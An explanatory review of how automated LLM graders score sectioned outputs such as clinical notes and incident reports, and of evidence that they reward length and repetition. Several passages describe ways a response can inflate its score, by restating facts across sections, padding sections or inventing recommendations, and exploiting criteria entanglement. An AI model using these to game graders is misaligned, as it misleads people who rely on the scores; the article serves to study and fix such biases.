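# Length and repetition biases in automated grading of structured language model outputs

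## How automated graders score a response divided into sections

Automated grading is the use of one language model to score text that another language model has written. Language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and besides chatting they now draft a good deal of ordinary working paper: doctors' notes, research reports, accounts of why a website went down. Documents like these have a fixed layout. The task requires certain headings, say Summary, Evidence, Cause and Recommendation, and the model fills them in; the result is a sectioned response. A second model, the grader, then scores it, usually against a rubric, which is a list of criteria with a weight for each. (The literature also calls the grader a judge, an autograder or a verifier.)

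Automated graders can give a response that states each fact once a lower score than one that repeats the same facts under several headings. The cause is disputed, and the competing explanations involve different parts of the grading procedure, so this section describes the procedure first.

### Why the headings, and why a second model

Ambient scribes are programs that transcribe the conversation between a patient and a clinician and draft a note for the patient's record. These notes are commonly divided into the four SOAP sections: Subjective (what the patient reports), Objective (what the examination and tests find), Assessment and Plan. Colleagues who open the record later go straight to the section they need, and they notice when text is in the wrong place. *Objectify, Don't Delete* (Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues, 2026) reviews a year of feedback on a commercial scribe. Of the 480 users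 who had left an unfavourable comment, at least 10 per cent complained of misplaced text, such as a treatment plan in the middle of the history.

Engineers who run online services want much the same from an incident report. *GALA* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that traces a fault through software made of many small services, then writes a summary with three remedies: a stopgap, a permanent fix and a measure against recurrence. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) gives a prompt for a post-mortem with five compulsory sections (Timeline, Impact Summary, Root Cause, Remediation Applied, Action Items) and an instruction to keep each one brief. A single fact, such as a full disk, fits naturally in nearly all five, so the report can easily repeat it. The same problem arises in the longer reports written by "deep research" systems, which search the literature over many steps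 and often produce many pages.

Human grading of model outputs is slow and expensive. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) compared seven versions of a note-writing system on 823 clinical cases, with ten notes per case for each version, or 57,610 notes in total. Each further version adds 8,230. Clinicians wrote the criteria for each case once, and a model then did the scoring. The RAND report *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) found that its best method of grading by model was in several cases as accurate as human graders without specialist training, and took less than a thousandth of the time and money. The human results came from a small pilot with three people per task.

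Cheaper automatic measures count the words and phrases that a text shares with a reference text, so they can miss a serious error that changes few words. Gupta and colleagues planted eleven kinds of defect, one at a time, in clinical notes. The overlap scores changed by at most 0.037 on a scale from 0 to 1, while model graders located the defects with a median recall of 0.95. But planted defects are easy to find, and the graders for misplaced text had a recall of 0.13 on the misplacements that clinicians had marked.

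### What the grader has to decide

The simplest method is to give the whole response one mark. The developer writes a single prompt with the task, the response, a scale and a description of each point on the scale, and the grader returns a number. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, used this method to mark school essays from 1 to 6. A mark of 4 doesn't show whether the essay lost marks for an error, an omission or its style, but it may still be accurate. Dev and colleagues tried five ways of setting up a grader on four collections of expert-graded answers. The single prompt did best overall, and a method that split the rubric into weighted sub-criteria did consistently worse. In the essay study, the best model's agreement with human raters reached 0.60 for an overall mark (1 would be perfect) but only 0.32 when it had to mark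 six traits of each essay. Those figures come from different collections of essays, which may explain some of the gap.

In a pairwise comparison, the grader receives two responses to the same task and picks the better one, without scoring either on a scale. The comparison is called rubric-free if the prompt contains no rubric. Enough comparisons produce a ranking, but Dev and colleagues point out that the method is of limited use when there is no second response or when the size of the difference matters. For research reports, the RACE method, which *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) adopts from an earlier benchmark, combines pairwise comparison with scoring. The grader first weights comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability to suit the task, then writes criteria under each, and then scores both the report and a high-quality reference report against those criteria.

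A grader can also score a document one section at a time, with a program averaging the scores. Developers often divide the grading by quality instead of by heading. *Towards Scalable SOAP Note Generation* (2025) used a grader to score clinical notes from 1 to 5 on each of four qualities: structure, readability, completeness and medical relevance. The paper's own system scored 20 out of 20 and its rivals scored 18 to 19, mostly because the grader found symptoms missing or assessments "less detailed" in the rivals' notes. When scores are this close to the maximum, the ranking can largely depend on small differences in apparent thoroughness. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) grades one dimension at a time and uses a finer scale of 0 to 10 for each criterion. Its prompt excludes factual accuracy because a separate system checks it.

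Most rubric benchmarks use yes/no verdicts on single criteria. An expert lists what a good response to each case would contain. For each criterion on the list, a program sends the grader the task, the whole response and that criterion, and the grader returns true or false with a short reason. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of Chinese medical cases, uses exactly 30 criteria per case and treats a garbled reply from the grader as "not met". *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software framework for rubric grading, also puts each criterion in a separate request, so that a good impression on one criterion is less likely to influence the verdict on the next.

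The verdicts are still fallible, more so on some criteria than on others. On 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, Rao and Callison-Burch's grader matched the reference label for factual accuracy 87 per cent of the time. When classifying the same responses by length, it correctly identified 70 per cent of the overly brief ones and 14 per cent of the verbose ones.

In claim-checking, a program splits the response into sentences or single claims, and a grader checks each one against a source, such as the transcript of the consultation. Claim precision is the share of claims that the source supports. It doesn't measure coverage, so Gupta and colleagues also extract the facts from the transcript and check whether the note wrongly leaves any out. Even in the 40 expert-written reference notes they tested, clinicians confirmed unsupported statements in 32 and missing facts in all 40.

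### HealthBench and the weighted sum

HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues released in 2025, is a large rubric benchmark. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), it contains 5,000 multi-turn medical conversations, for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 different criteria. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, but never zero. The answers are free-form and don't need headings, but the same method can grade text divided into sections. For example, *Health-SCORE* (2026), which builds training rewards from health rubrics, has a criterion that gives credit for SOAP formatting with sections and headers.

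HealthBench has presence-based criteria, which a response meets by containing something, such as advice to call an ambulance, and absence-based criteria, which describe faults to avoid. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied the benchmark's criteria to 3,474 of the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results. Of 41,180 criteria, 28,962 described content to show and 12,218 described content to avoid, with a median of 12 criteria per summary. The paper also measured how well the grader, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians on a sample of 3,000 responses. The grader scored 0.71 on a measure that weighs "met" and "not met" equally and on which 1 is perfect agreement. A single verdict is therefore weak evidence, and a benchmark relies on the errors averaging out, which does not happen when they all lean in one direction.

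A program then turns the verdicts into a score. Let $w_i$ be the weight of criterion $i$, and let $v_i$ be 1 if the grader finds the criterion met and 0 if it does not. In the version that Rao and Callison-Burch give for rubrics with at least one positive weight, the normalised weighted sum is

$$\text{score} = \operatorname{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}\right)$$

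The clip turns any value below 0 into 0 and any value above 1 into 1. HealthBench uses the same fraction but clips only the average over all conversations, so a single response can have a negative score. A criterion with a negative weight describes a fault, so marking it "met" means that the response has that fault. The denominator is the sum of only the positive weights, which is the highest possible total.

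Suppose an incident report correctly names the service that failed and cites a log entry as evidence, but blames a second service that was working normally and recommends no permanent fix.

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the service that failed | +5 | met | 5 |
| Cites evidence for the diagnosis | +3 | met | 3 |
| Recommends a permanent fix | +2 | not met | 0 |
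| Blames a service that was working normally | −4 | met | −4 |

The points sum to 4, the positive weights to 10, and the score is 0.40. Without the false accusation it would be 0.80.

Shah and colleagues allow only positive weights in their rubrics and begin each criterion with "Reward for". Under their convention, the last line of the table would read "Reward for not blaming a healthy service", with a weight of +4. The report fails that criterion, so it would score 8 points out of 14, or 0.57, even though neither the report nor anyone's opinion of it has changed. A blank page would score 0 under the table's convention and 0.29 under theirs. Their rubrics must also include one criterion on completeness and one on not repeating what the patient's chart already holds. The latter discourages copying the old record into the new note but does not cover repetition within the note itself.

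Additive aggregation scores each criterion separately and takes the weighted sum. Conjunctive aggregation gives credit for a group of criteria only when the response meets all of them. Zheng and colleagues chose a method between the two because they thought that averaging rewards responses that meet scattered criteria but miss an essential safety check. Their method gives a response zero until it meets any 10 of its 30 criteria, and partial credit after that. Eleven leading models met between 39.6 and 52.1 per cent of the criteria, but their thresholded scores were between 17.8 and 32.9 per cent.

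### Length effect, length bias and repetition credit

A length effect is any association between the length of a response and its score, whatever the cause. If 600-word incident reports score higher on average than 200-word ones, that is a length effect. It may be harmless, since perhaps the long reports recommend the permanent fix that the short ones leave out. The effect can also be deliberate. *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of online medical consultations, includes length limits in its rubric because the consultation platform holds its physicians to such a limit.

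Length bias is the part of the length effect that remains when the content stays the same. To measure it, an experimenter needs a short and a long version of one report that make exactly the same claims. The report in the table scored 0.40, so a wordier version with the same diagnosis, evidence and false accusation, and still no permanent fix, should also score 0.40. If the grader mistakes the extra words for a recommendation and marks the third criterion as met, the score rises to 0.60, and the additional 0.20 is length bias.

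Repetition credit is score that a response gains by restating a claim it has already made. The formula counts each criterion at most once, because $v_i$ is never more than 1. Under yes/no grading, a restatement therefore raises the score only if it changes some other verdict. If the grader marks each section separately, a restatement can also raise the score by filling out a section that would otherwise look thin. Repetition usually adds words without adding claims, so a test for length bias will often detect it, but either effect can occur without the other. Courtesies and linking phrases might raise a score without restating anything, and a writer who cuts one fact to make room to restate another might gain repetition credit while the report stays the same length.

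Repetition has no settled definition in sectioned text. Gupta and colleagues check for redundancy only within sections, because reviewers' judgements of duplication across sections were unstable. If a statement appears both in its proper section and in one where it does not belong, their graders record it as misplaced text.

Developers can use the same scores for training as well as measurement. They have a model write many responses, have a grader score each one, and adjust the model so that high-scoring responses become more probable. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes the usual form, in which the weighted sum is the reward and a penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point.

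A long, repetitive response may outscore a concise one for several reasons. The grader model may favour longer text as such. Longer responses may also tend to contain more of what the reader needs, in which case the higher score is deserved. Or the rubric's criteria, and the way their scores are combined, may produce the same ranking even if the grader makes no errors. All three may contribute to a gap of 0.20 between two reports.

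## How scoring by section penalises short answers and credits repetition

A grader can judge every criterion correctly and still score a concise report lower than a repetitive one. The example below uses an invented incident report and a rubric designed to make this effect easy to see, so its score gap does not indicate how large such gaps are in practice.

### Two reports on a full disk

An online shop's checkout has failed because a disk filled up, and two models have diagnosed the fault correctly. The task requires four sections. Answer A states each fact once:

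- Summary: Checkout was down from 14:02 to 14:31.
- Evidence: The database log records failed writes from 14:01.
- Cause: The database server's disk was full.
- Recommendation: Delete old logs automatically every night.

Answer B contains the same facts but is twelve words longer. Its Summary adds "because the database server's disk was full", and its Recommendation opens with "Because the disk was full".

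The rubric has six criteria of equal weight, and each names a section of the report. Suppose a program splits the report at its headings and, for each criterion, shows the grader only the section it names.

| Criterion | A, one section shown | B, one section shown | A, fact accepted anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary states the event | met | met | met |
| Summary states the cause | not met | met | met |
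| Evidence cites the log | met | met | met |
| Cause states the cause | met | met | met |
| Recommendation names the fix | met | met | met |
| Recommendation cites the cause | not met | met | met |
| Score | 4/6 = 0.67 | 6/6 = 1.00 | 6/6 = 1.00 |

Answer B gains 0.33 by stating the cause in three places instead of one. More generally, if a rubric has $k$ equally weighted criteria and $d$ of them require the same fact in different sections, an answer earns $1/k$ for stating the fact once and $d/k$ for stating it in all $d$ sections. The repetition credit is the difference, $(d-1)/k$. Here $d$ is 3 and $k$ is 6.

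The gap closes if the grader is allowed to accept a fact from anywhere in the report, as in the last column. Merging the three criteria about the cause into one, "States the cause", also closes it, because both answers then meet all four remaining criteria.

Showing the grader the whole report is not enough. If the criterion is still "Summary states the cause", a careful grader will mark it as not met when the Summary omits the cause. That verdict is sometimes right. If the head of engineering reads only summaries, Answer A deserves to lose the point for leaving the cause out of its Summary. The last criterion is harder to defend because most people who reach the Recommendation have just read the Cause, although a clinician who jumps straight to the Plan in a patient's note might disagree.

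Under this rubric, repeating a claim can also raise a score but never lower it. If the disk in fact had plenty of space, both answers fail all three criteria about the cause and score 0.50, even though B makes the false claim three times. If the diagnosis is right, B scores 1.00 and A scores 0.67. A model that is unsure of its diagnosis therefore does best to repeat it, unless the rubric deducts points for each false statement.

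### How layout changes the score

In the example, the grader sees one section at a time. Rao and Callison-Burch's Autorubric and many other rubric graders instead assess one criterion at a time against the whole text. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of long research reports, does the same. A grader that works this way can see the sentence in A's Cause section whichever criterion it is assessing.

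The prompt's wording can still restrict the grader to one part of the response. The grading prompt in *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) includes the full response but tells the grader to judge only the criterion's "stated local boundary" and to count partial satisfaction as zero. This keeps a response from losing a point because another part is weak, but it also prevents a sound part elsewhere from making up for a gap. Answer A would therefore probably still fail "Summary states the cause".

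Graders also seem to be less reliable when they have to match a criterion to a particular part of a text. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,486 cases in which a grader must decide whether a response meets one criterion. Most of the models tested did worst on compositional instructions, where the grader has to work out the structure of the task and find the part of the response that each criterion concerns. On the harder cases, OpenAI's o3 scored 67 out of 100 for these instructions and 79 overall (the measure, macro-F1, gives equal weight to "met" and "not met"). The open model gpt-oss-120b scored 55 and 72. A rubric that ties every criterion to a heading may therefore cause grading errors beyond the credit it gives for repetition.

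Overlapping criteria give a fact more weight than the rubric's author may have intended. In the example, the cause accounts for half of the total score, and for a quarter after the merger. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), a study of medical benchmarks, lists this rubric failure as "Redundant", meaning that several criteria test the same requirement, so the response gains or loses more than once for the same behaviour. The list is part of RIFT, a taxonomy introduced in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026). That paper distinguishes a rubric's reliability (whether it gives reproducible results) from its content validity (whether its content supports the intended reading of those results). A check of reliability alone would miss the overlap, because even if a hundred graders agreed on all six verdicts for Answer A, the cause would still count three times.

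Sensible advice on writing criteria can produce duplicates. *Rubricon* (2026) recommends splitting any criterion that contains two requirements, so that a partly correct response earns partial credit. "Includes the Greek alphabet and states that it has 24 letters" becomes two criteria, though facts that are useless apart, such as a latitude and a longitude, stay together. Splitting "Recommendation names the fix and cites the cause" in the same way produces the last two lines of the example's rubric, one of which duplicates a requirement from another section. The prompt that *Chasing the Tail* (2025) uses to generate rubrics asks for a criterion for each supporting detail, on the grounds that each develops the answer from a slightly different angle. A model could easily satisfy that request with near-duplicates, even though the prompt also asks for mutually exclusive criteria.

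*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adopted a firmer rule. Its rubrics contain 6,411 criteria for 1,536 medical items, and the physicians were not to score any medical claim more than once within an item. Where one criterion included another, or was its cause, they merged the two or broke them down further until a grader could judge each independently. In the incident report, merging leaves "States the cause". Breaking the criteria down further might replace "Recommendation cites the cause" with "The recommended fix would stop the fault from recurring". Answer A meets that criterion without mentioning the disk again. The new criterion also tests something the old one did not, since a report can cite the cause and then recommend a useless fix.

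It is unclear how common duplicates are. In *CLR-voyance* (2026), a project on decision support for hospital patients, clinicians reviewed rubrics written by a model and mentioned a duplicate criterion only twice in their comments. *CLR-voyance* calls the result an inflated denominator, but a duplicate can raise or lower the score. If a report meets four of six criteria (0.67), duplicating a met criterion raises the score to 5/7, or 0.71, while duplicating an unmet one lowers it to 4/7, or 0.57. Reviewers who look for repeated questions may also miss the kind of overlap in the example, because its three criteria about the cause each refer to a different section.

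A report can lose points because of its headings even without any overlap. Suppose Answer A puts the log entry and the full disk under a single heading, "Evidence and cause". A program that searches for the exact headings finds neither "Evidence" nor "Cause" and sends the grader two blanks. The score falls from 0.67 to 0.33, although the report still contains every fact. Answer B would lose the same amount if it merged the same headings, but the writer of a short report has more reason to merge them, because two one-line sections look odd. A rubric can test layout in a separate criterion, as *Health-SCORE* does when it gives credit for SOAP formatting. A report with merged headings then fails that criterion, but the verdicts on its content don't change.

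Sometimes a section has nothing to report. For example, if a supplier's network failed and the supplier has already repaired it, the shop has nothing to fix, and an honest Recommendation reads "Not applicable". If the grader marks both of that section's criteria as not met, the report can score at most 0.67, and only if its Summary also repeats the cause. A report that invents a task ("Because the supplier's network failed, schedule a review of suppliers") can score 1.00. The grader can instead drop criteria that don't apply from both the numerator and the denominator of the score.

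Developers face a similar choice when a grader returns no usable verdict. *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark built from Brazilian university entrance exams, scores evaluation errors as zero. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, let graders answer "cannot assess" and exclude those answers when calculating the graders' accuracy. Scoring zero protects better against a model that learns to provoke errors, but it penalises a correct report with an empty section more harshly.

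Scoring each section separately and then averaging the sections changes the weights again. Answer A would get 0.5 for Summary, 1 for Evidence, 1 for Cause and 0.5 for Recommendation, an average of 0.75, so the gap to B narrows to 0.25. The single criterion under Evidence now counts for a quarter of the total, and each of the two under Summary counts for an eighth. *BLUEX v2* weights criteria in the same way, giving each an equal share of its subquestion and then averaging over all 880 subquestions.

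When a grader marks each section on a scale and all sections count equally, filler can raise the score of the whole report. For example, a five-section report on a fault that no customer noticed might include a section on customer impact. The grader might give "None" 2 out of 10 and a sixty-word paragraph with the same meaning 7 out of 10. The longer answer would add 0.10 to the report's overall score, on a scale of 0 to 1. Improving the section on the cause by five marks would add the same amount but take far more work. Whether graders mark filler up in this way depends on the grader model.

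### Grading criteria one at a time or together

Whatever text the grader sees, a developer can send it the criteria one at a time or send the whole rubric in one request. The usual argument for sending them one at a time, and the one behind Autorubric, is that a good impression on one criterion can influence the verdict on the next. Psychologists call this the halo effect and have documented it in human raters for over a century.

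Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Curse of Knowledge*, describe a similar tendency in language models, which they call criteria entanglement. A model grading a text on several criteria tends to give similar scores on all of them, even if the text is objectively weaker on some. They had a model alter texts to exploit this tendency and counted how often a grader's score then rose by more than a set amount. In creative writing, the score rose that much in 19 to 38 per cent of cases across five graders, compared with 4 to 19 per cent for unaltered texts. The effect was smaller in role-play dialogues, where the grader deducts points on each dimension independently. The rates were 9 to 28 per cent for altered dialogues and 4 to 15 per cent for unaltered ones, and with GPT-4o-mini the altered dialogues did worse than the originals.

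In a sectioned report, entanglement might cause a polished Summary to raise the mark for a thin Evidence section, or a one-line Evidence section to lower the mark for a good Summary. Li and colleagues did not test sections, but either effect would make the four marks less informative than they look.

Grading one dimension at a time can also lead graders to report faults that don't exist. On dialogues with up to 20 known faults, graders that assessed all dimensions together reported at most about 15. Graders that assessed each dimension separately had no such limit, but they reported one or two faults in dialogues that had none. A short section with no faults could lose marks in the same way.

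*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues at Princeton, 2026) provides the most detailed comparison. Six models judged 500 exchanges between a user and an AI system against 57 rules simplified from the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave. Each model judged every exchange against each rule alone, and also against all 57 in one request with a verdict on each. Verdicts differed significantly between the two settings for 65 to 79 per cent of the rules, depending on the model. Almost all of the shifts were towards leniency, with models finding fewer violations of a rule when they judged it alongside the others.

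In their summary of the study, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues describe a chatbot that told a parent melatonin was generally safe for a ten-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule against regulated advice, but found no violations when given the full set of rules.

Many of the largest shifts were in rules about style, and every grader was more lenient on "Be concise and conversational". If the same happens with rubrics, graders will apply a criterion against padding less strictly in a long rubric than on its own, and answers like B will escape the deduction. Leniency could also help Answer A, because a grader that sees all six criteria at once might excuse the missing cause in the Summary. The study tested rules of conduct, not section criteria, so it cannot show which effect would be larger.

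Liao and colleagues also measured how often the verdict on the whole set of rules contradicted the separate verdicts. This happened in 10–30 per cent of exchanges with two rules and 40–80 per cent with all 57. Part of the increase arises because more checks create more chances for error. If each separate check wrongly reports a violation 1 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, 57 checks will produce at least one false report in about 44 per cent of exchanges. Comparing the verdicts rule by rule avoids this problem, but it cannot show which verdict is correct, because the Model Spec has no answer key.

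Requiring the grader to write out a verdict on every rule before its overall verdict reduced contradictions for three models but increased them for two. Liao and colleagues got better results by training one grader, Gemma-4-31B, to make its overall verdict agree with its separate ones, which reduced the rate of contradiction on new exchanges from 71 to 38 per cent. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) similarly trains a grader given a rubric with many criteria to reason as it does when given only one. Both methods treat the separate verdicts as the standard, though Liao and colleagues acknowledge that training the separate verdicts to agree with the overall one would be equally valid.

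Some evidence suggests that the separate verdicts are more accurate. Pan and colleagues found that graders did better with one criterion at a time than with the whole checklist, and that different graders agreed more closely when they also had to explain their reasoning. However, the way the benchmark was built probably favours grading one criterion at a time. Four graders first marked each response against its full checklist, and Pan and colleagues discarded every criterion on which all four agreed. This left only cases where whole-checklist grading had produced disagreement, and later rounds of closer grading supplied the reference labels. Human annotators agreed with those labels 85 per cent of the time on a sample of 160 cases.

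Other results suggest that the choice matters less than the criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch ran three graders both ways on 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion, and their main conclusions about whether cheap classifiers can replace such graders held either way. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) gave graders the same six hand-written checks in three forms. The graders passed 95.8 per cent of correct reports with either a yes/no checklist or a scale of 1 to 5 for each check, and 97.9 per cent with a single paragraph. They caught every flaw with all three forms. With a checklist that a model had written, they passed at most 4.2 per cent of the same correct reports.

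Sending the criteria one at a time does not solve the problem with Answer A. Each request contains only one criterion, so the grader cannot check whether it has already given credit for the cause. A grader that sees the whole rubric could detect the repetition, but none of these experiments tested whether graders do, or whether they would then withhold the extra credit.

### Evidence from reports and clinical answers

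*ResearchRubrics* graded research reports from three commercial systems against 2,593 expert-written criteria for 101 tasks. Longer reports tended to score higher. The correlation between length and score was about 0.24 to 0.28 for the systems from Google and OpenAI, enough to account for only 6 to 8 per cent of the variation in scores. It was lower for Perplexity's system, which wrote the shortest reports. The grader had the entire report for every criterion, so reading sections in isolation cannot explain the correlation, but overlapping criteria might contribute to it.

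Sharma and colleagues think the longer reports mostly contain more information, so they meet more criteria. They acknowledge that a bias towards length may also affect verdicts on single criteria, and say that separating the two effects would require experiments that vary length while holding the information constant.

The clinical benchmark forbids duplicates, but its scores still rose when prompts asked for longer answers. If the physicians applied their rule consistently, removing duplicate claims does not remove the length effect. The benchmark also penalises short answers for reasons unrelated to repetition. For cases based on laboratory reports, some criteria require the response to state the medical rule that applies and name a source for it, usually a Chinese guideline, but the prompt asks only for an interpretation of the case. Models earned 0.165 of the available points on these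 criteria and 0.366 on those for applying the evidence to the patient. Zhao and colleagues accept that a response can reach the correct conclusion and still lose points for not naming its source. They defend the requirement because a named source lets a clinician check the recommendation. That is a good reason to want a source, but it would be fairer to ask for one in the prompt.

Clinical-note graders that check for redundancy only within a section, such as those of Gupta and colleagues, could also miss the repetition in Answer B.

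None of these studies isolates the effect of grading section by section. A direct test would take pairs of reports like A and B that make the same claims, grade them on the same criteria, and change only whether the grader sees the named section or the whole report. Repeating the test with the duplicate criteria merged would separate the effect of reading sections in isolation from the effect of overlapping criteria.

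## The view that graders prefer longer text

In the incident-report example, the rubric favoured repetition even though the grader made no mistakes. A simpler explanation is that language models give long answers higher scores whatever the rubric. If that is right, merging duplicate criteria will do little to help concise reports, and developers need a better grader or better instructions for the one they have.

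Graders may learn to prefer longer text from their training. Developers train chatbots partly on records of which of two answers people preferred, and people often prefer the longer one. In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) found that tendency in HH-RLHF, a collection of such records, and suggest that models may have learned to use length as a shortcut. Rao and Callison-Burch found that graders can also be poor at noticing padding. The best evidence comes from experiments in which a grader chooses the longer of two answers with the same content. The longer answer has no extra information that could explain the choice, and a rubric's arithmetic can't explain it if the grader is only comparing two answers.

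### Changing the length and nothing else

A test of length bias needs many pairs of answers that make the same claims, one short and one long. The experimenter counts how often the longer answer does better. In a pairwise comparison, an unbiased grader should declare a tie or choose the shorter answer because it is quicker to read.

Some graders favour whichever answer comes first, so careful experimenters present each pair in both orders. Graders also change their verdicts for no apparent reason. If 3 per cent of verdicts change when a grader grades the same pair again, and 8 per cent change when one answer is made longer, the added length accounts for only about 5 percentage points.

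A count of changed verdicts doesn't show which way the grader leans. A signed score does:

$$b = P(\text{grader prefers the longer}) - P(\text{grader prefers the shorter})$$

Suppose a grader judges 50 pairs and chooses the longer answer 30 times, the shorter 10 times, and neither 10 times. Then $b$ is 0.60 − 0.20, or +0.40. The value of $b$ ranges from −1, for a grader that always chooses the shorter answer, to +1, for one that always chooses the longer.

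It is difficult to lengthen an answer while keeping its content the same. Even Answer B, the repetitive report on the full disk, might serve a hurried reader better than Answer A. A language model that expands an answer may also make it clearer or add a mistake, so the result depends on how good the longer versions are.

### The repetitive-list test

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of the test in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They took 23 model answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase every item without adding information, and put the rephrased items in front of the originals, so a list of five became a list of ten. A grader failed if it judged the padded answer better than the original.

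Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3 per cent), while GPT-4 failed on two (8.7 per cent). All three graders could recognise a tie, since they declared one whenever the two answers were identical.

One question was about the central dogma of molecular biology. The padded answer defined transcription and translation twice, with the extra definitions labelled "rephrased". GPT-3.5 called it more comprehensive, and Claude-v1 called it "fuller and more insightful". GPT-4 pointed out the redundancy and chose the concise answer.

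The evidence for Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 is about as clear as a test with 23 answers can be. The test does not separate length from repetition, because the padding consists entirely of repeats. It also suggests that the fault is specific to certain models, because GPT-4 graded the same answers and almost always avoided the mistake.

### Comparing graders with people

Saito and colleagues wanted to test more than lists. They had a small model, Vicuna-7B, write 100 answers to each of three creative prompts, such as a blog post about a trip to Hawaii, and asked GPT-4 to choose between pairs of answers to the same prompt. They showed GPT-4 every pair in both orders and counted a draw unless it chose the same answer twice. GPT-4 tended to prefer the longer answer, and almost always did when the difference in length was large. Saito and colleagues do not treat this as proof of bias, because the longer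 answers may have been better.

They therefore compared GPT-4's choices with those that people had made in HH-RLHF. When people had chosen the longer answer, GPT-4 usually agreed with them. When people had chosen the shorter one, it often still picked the longer. Their measure of verbosity bias is the difference between the two rates of disagreement:

$$P(\text{disagrees} \mid \text{people chose the shorter}) - P(\text{disagrees} \mid \text{people chose the longer})$$

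GPT-4 scored 0.328 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.428. GPT-4 appears much more susceptible to length bias here than it did in the repetitive-list test. The measure penalises a grader only for differing from human judgments, so it allows for cases where length affects quality.

But the experiment does not hold content fixed, so an unbiased grader can get a positive value. Suppose the longer answer is truly better in 70 per cent of pairs, and people and the grader each make independent mistakes in 20 per cent of pairs, whatever the lengths. People then choose the shorter answer in 38 per cent of pairs and the longer in 62 per cent. They and the grader disagree in 32 per cent of pairs, half in each direction. The rate of disagreement is 16/38, or 0.42, when people choose the shorter answer and 16/62, or 0.26, when they choose the longer. The measure is therefore 0.16, even though length does not affect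 the grader. Some of GPT-4's 0.328 could arise in the same way. Conversely, if people have a length bias, a grader that shares it will look unbiased.

### CALM: lengthening the worse answer

In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) test graders for twelve biases without needing human choices. Their framework, CALM, alters one feature of an answer or prompt and checks whether the verdict changes. To test for length bias, they had GPT-4-Turbo write a better and a worse answer to each of 500 questions, mostly in mathematics and science. They then told it to lengthen the worse answer without adding anything beyond the scope of the original.

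Each grader judged the original pair twice, then judged the pair with the lengthened answer. The robustness rate is the share of pairs on which the grader gave the same verdict after the lengthening. The consistency rate is the share on which it gave the same verdict both times it judged the original pair. The consistency rate minus the robustness rate is the share of pairs whose verdicts changed in a way that chance does not explain.

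| Grader | Consistency rate | Robustness rate | Extra changes per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.998 | 0.977 | 2.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.999 | 0.952 | 4.7 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.990 | 0.915 | 7.5 |
| GLM-4 | 0.970 | 0.887 | 8.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.998 | 0.900 | 9.8 |
| Qwen2-72B | 0.994 | 0.884 | 11.0 |

These effects are modest, partly because of the design. One answer is always better than the other, so length must outweigh a real difference in quality to change the verdict. Ye and colleagues suggest that clear differences in quality protected the graders from this bias on this set of questions. They also found that verdicts became less stable as the worse answer grew longer.

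The test is poor at detecting a bias against longer text. A grader usually chooses the better answer at the start, and one biased against padding will choose it again after the other answer is padded. Ye and colleagues nevertheless report that some graders seemed biased against very wordy answers, while others favoured longer ones.

Five reviewers checked the alterations. By majority vote, they found that the lengthening had worked in every case and had introduced no other bias in 92.8 per cent of cases. But lengthening an answer can also change its tone. In a published example, a terse calculation of a dot product becomes "First, let's look at the top numbers, ya know?" A grader that dislikes slang would stay with the better answer, which would hide any preference it had for length.

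### Padding some answers and cutting others

When two reports make the same claims, as A and B do, the grader can't rely on such a difference in quality. Soumik (2026) tested this kind of case with five graders in *Judging the Judges*. The experiments ran between April and June 2025, so all five graders are older than the paper.

For the expansion pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 50 questions on subjects from coding to creative writing, then wrote a version of each answer with more elaboration but no new facts. The average length rose from 64 words to 178. For the truncation pairs, Soumik took 25 thorough answers, averaging 485 words, and cut each at the end of a sentence, keeping about 40 per cent of its length, so the longer answer in these pairs has more content.

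The expansion pairs alone cannot distinguish a careful grader from one that chooses at random. Both would score about 0, the careful grader because it would see that the two answers make the same claims. The truncation pairs separate the two graders, because the random one would choose the complete answer only half the time. However, a grader that looked only at length would get every truncation pair right.

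The table gives the signed score $b$ on the expansion pairs under three prompts and, for the plain prompt only, the share of truncation pairs in which the grader chose the complete answer.

| Grader | Plain prompt | With reasoning | With reasoning, rubric and both orders | Truncation pairs correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 1.00 |
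| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 0.96 |
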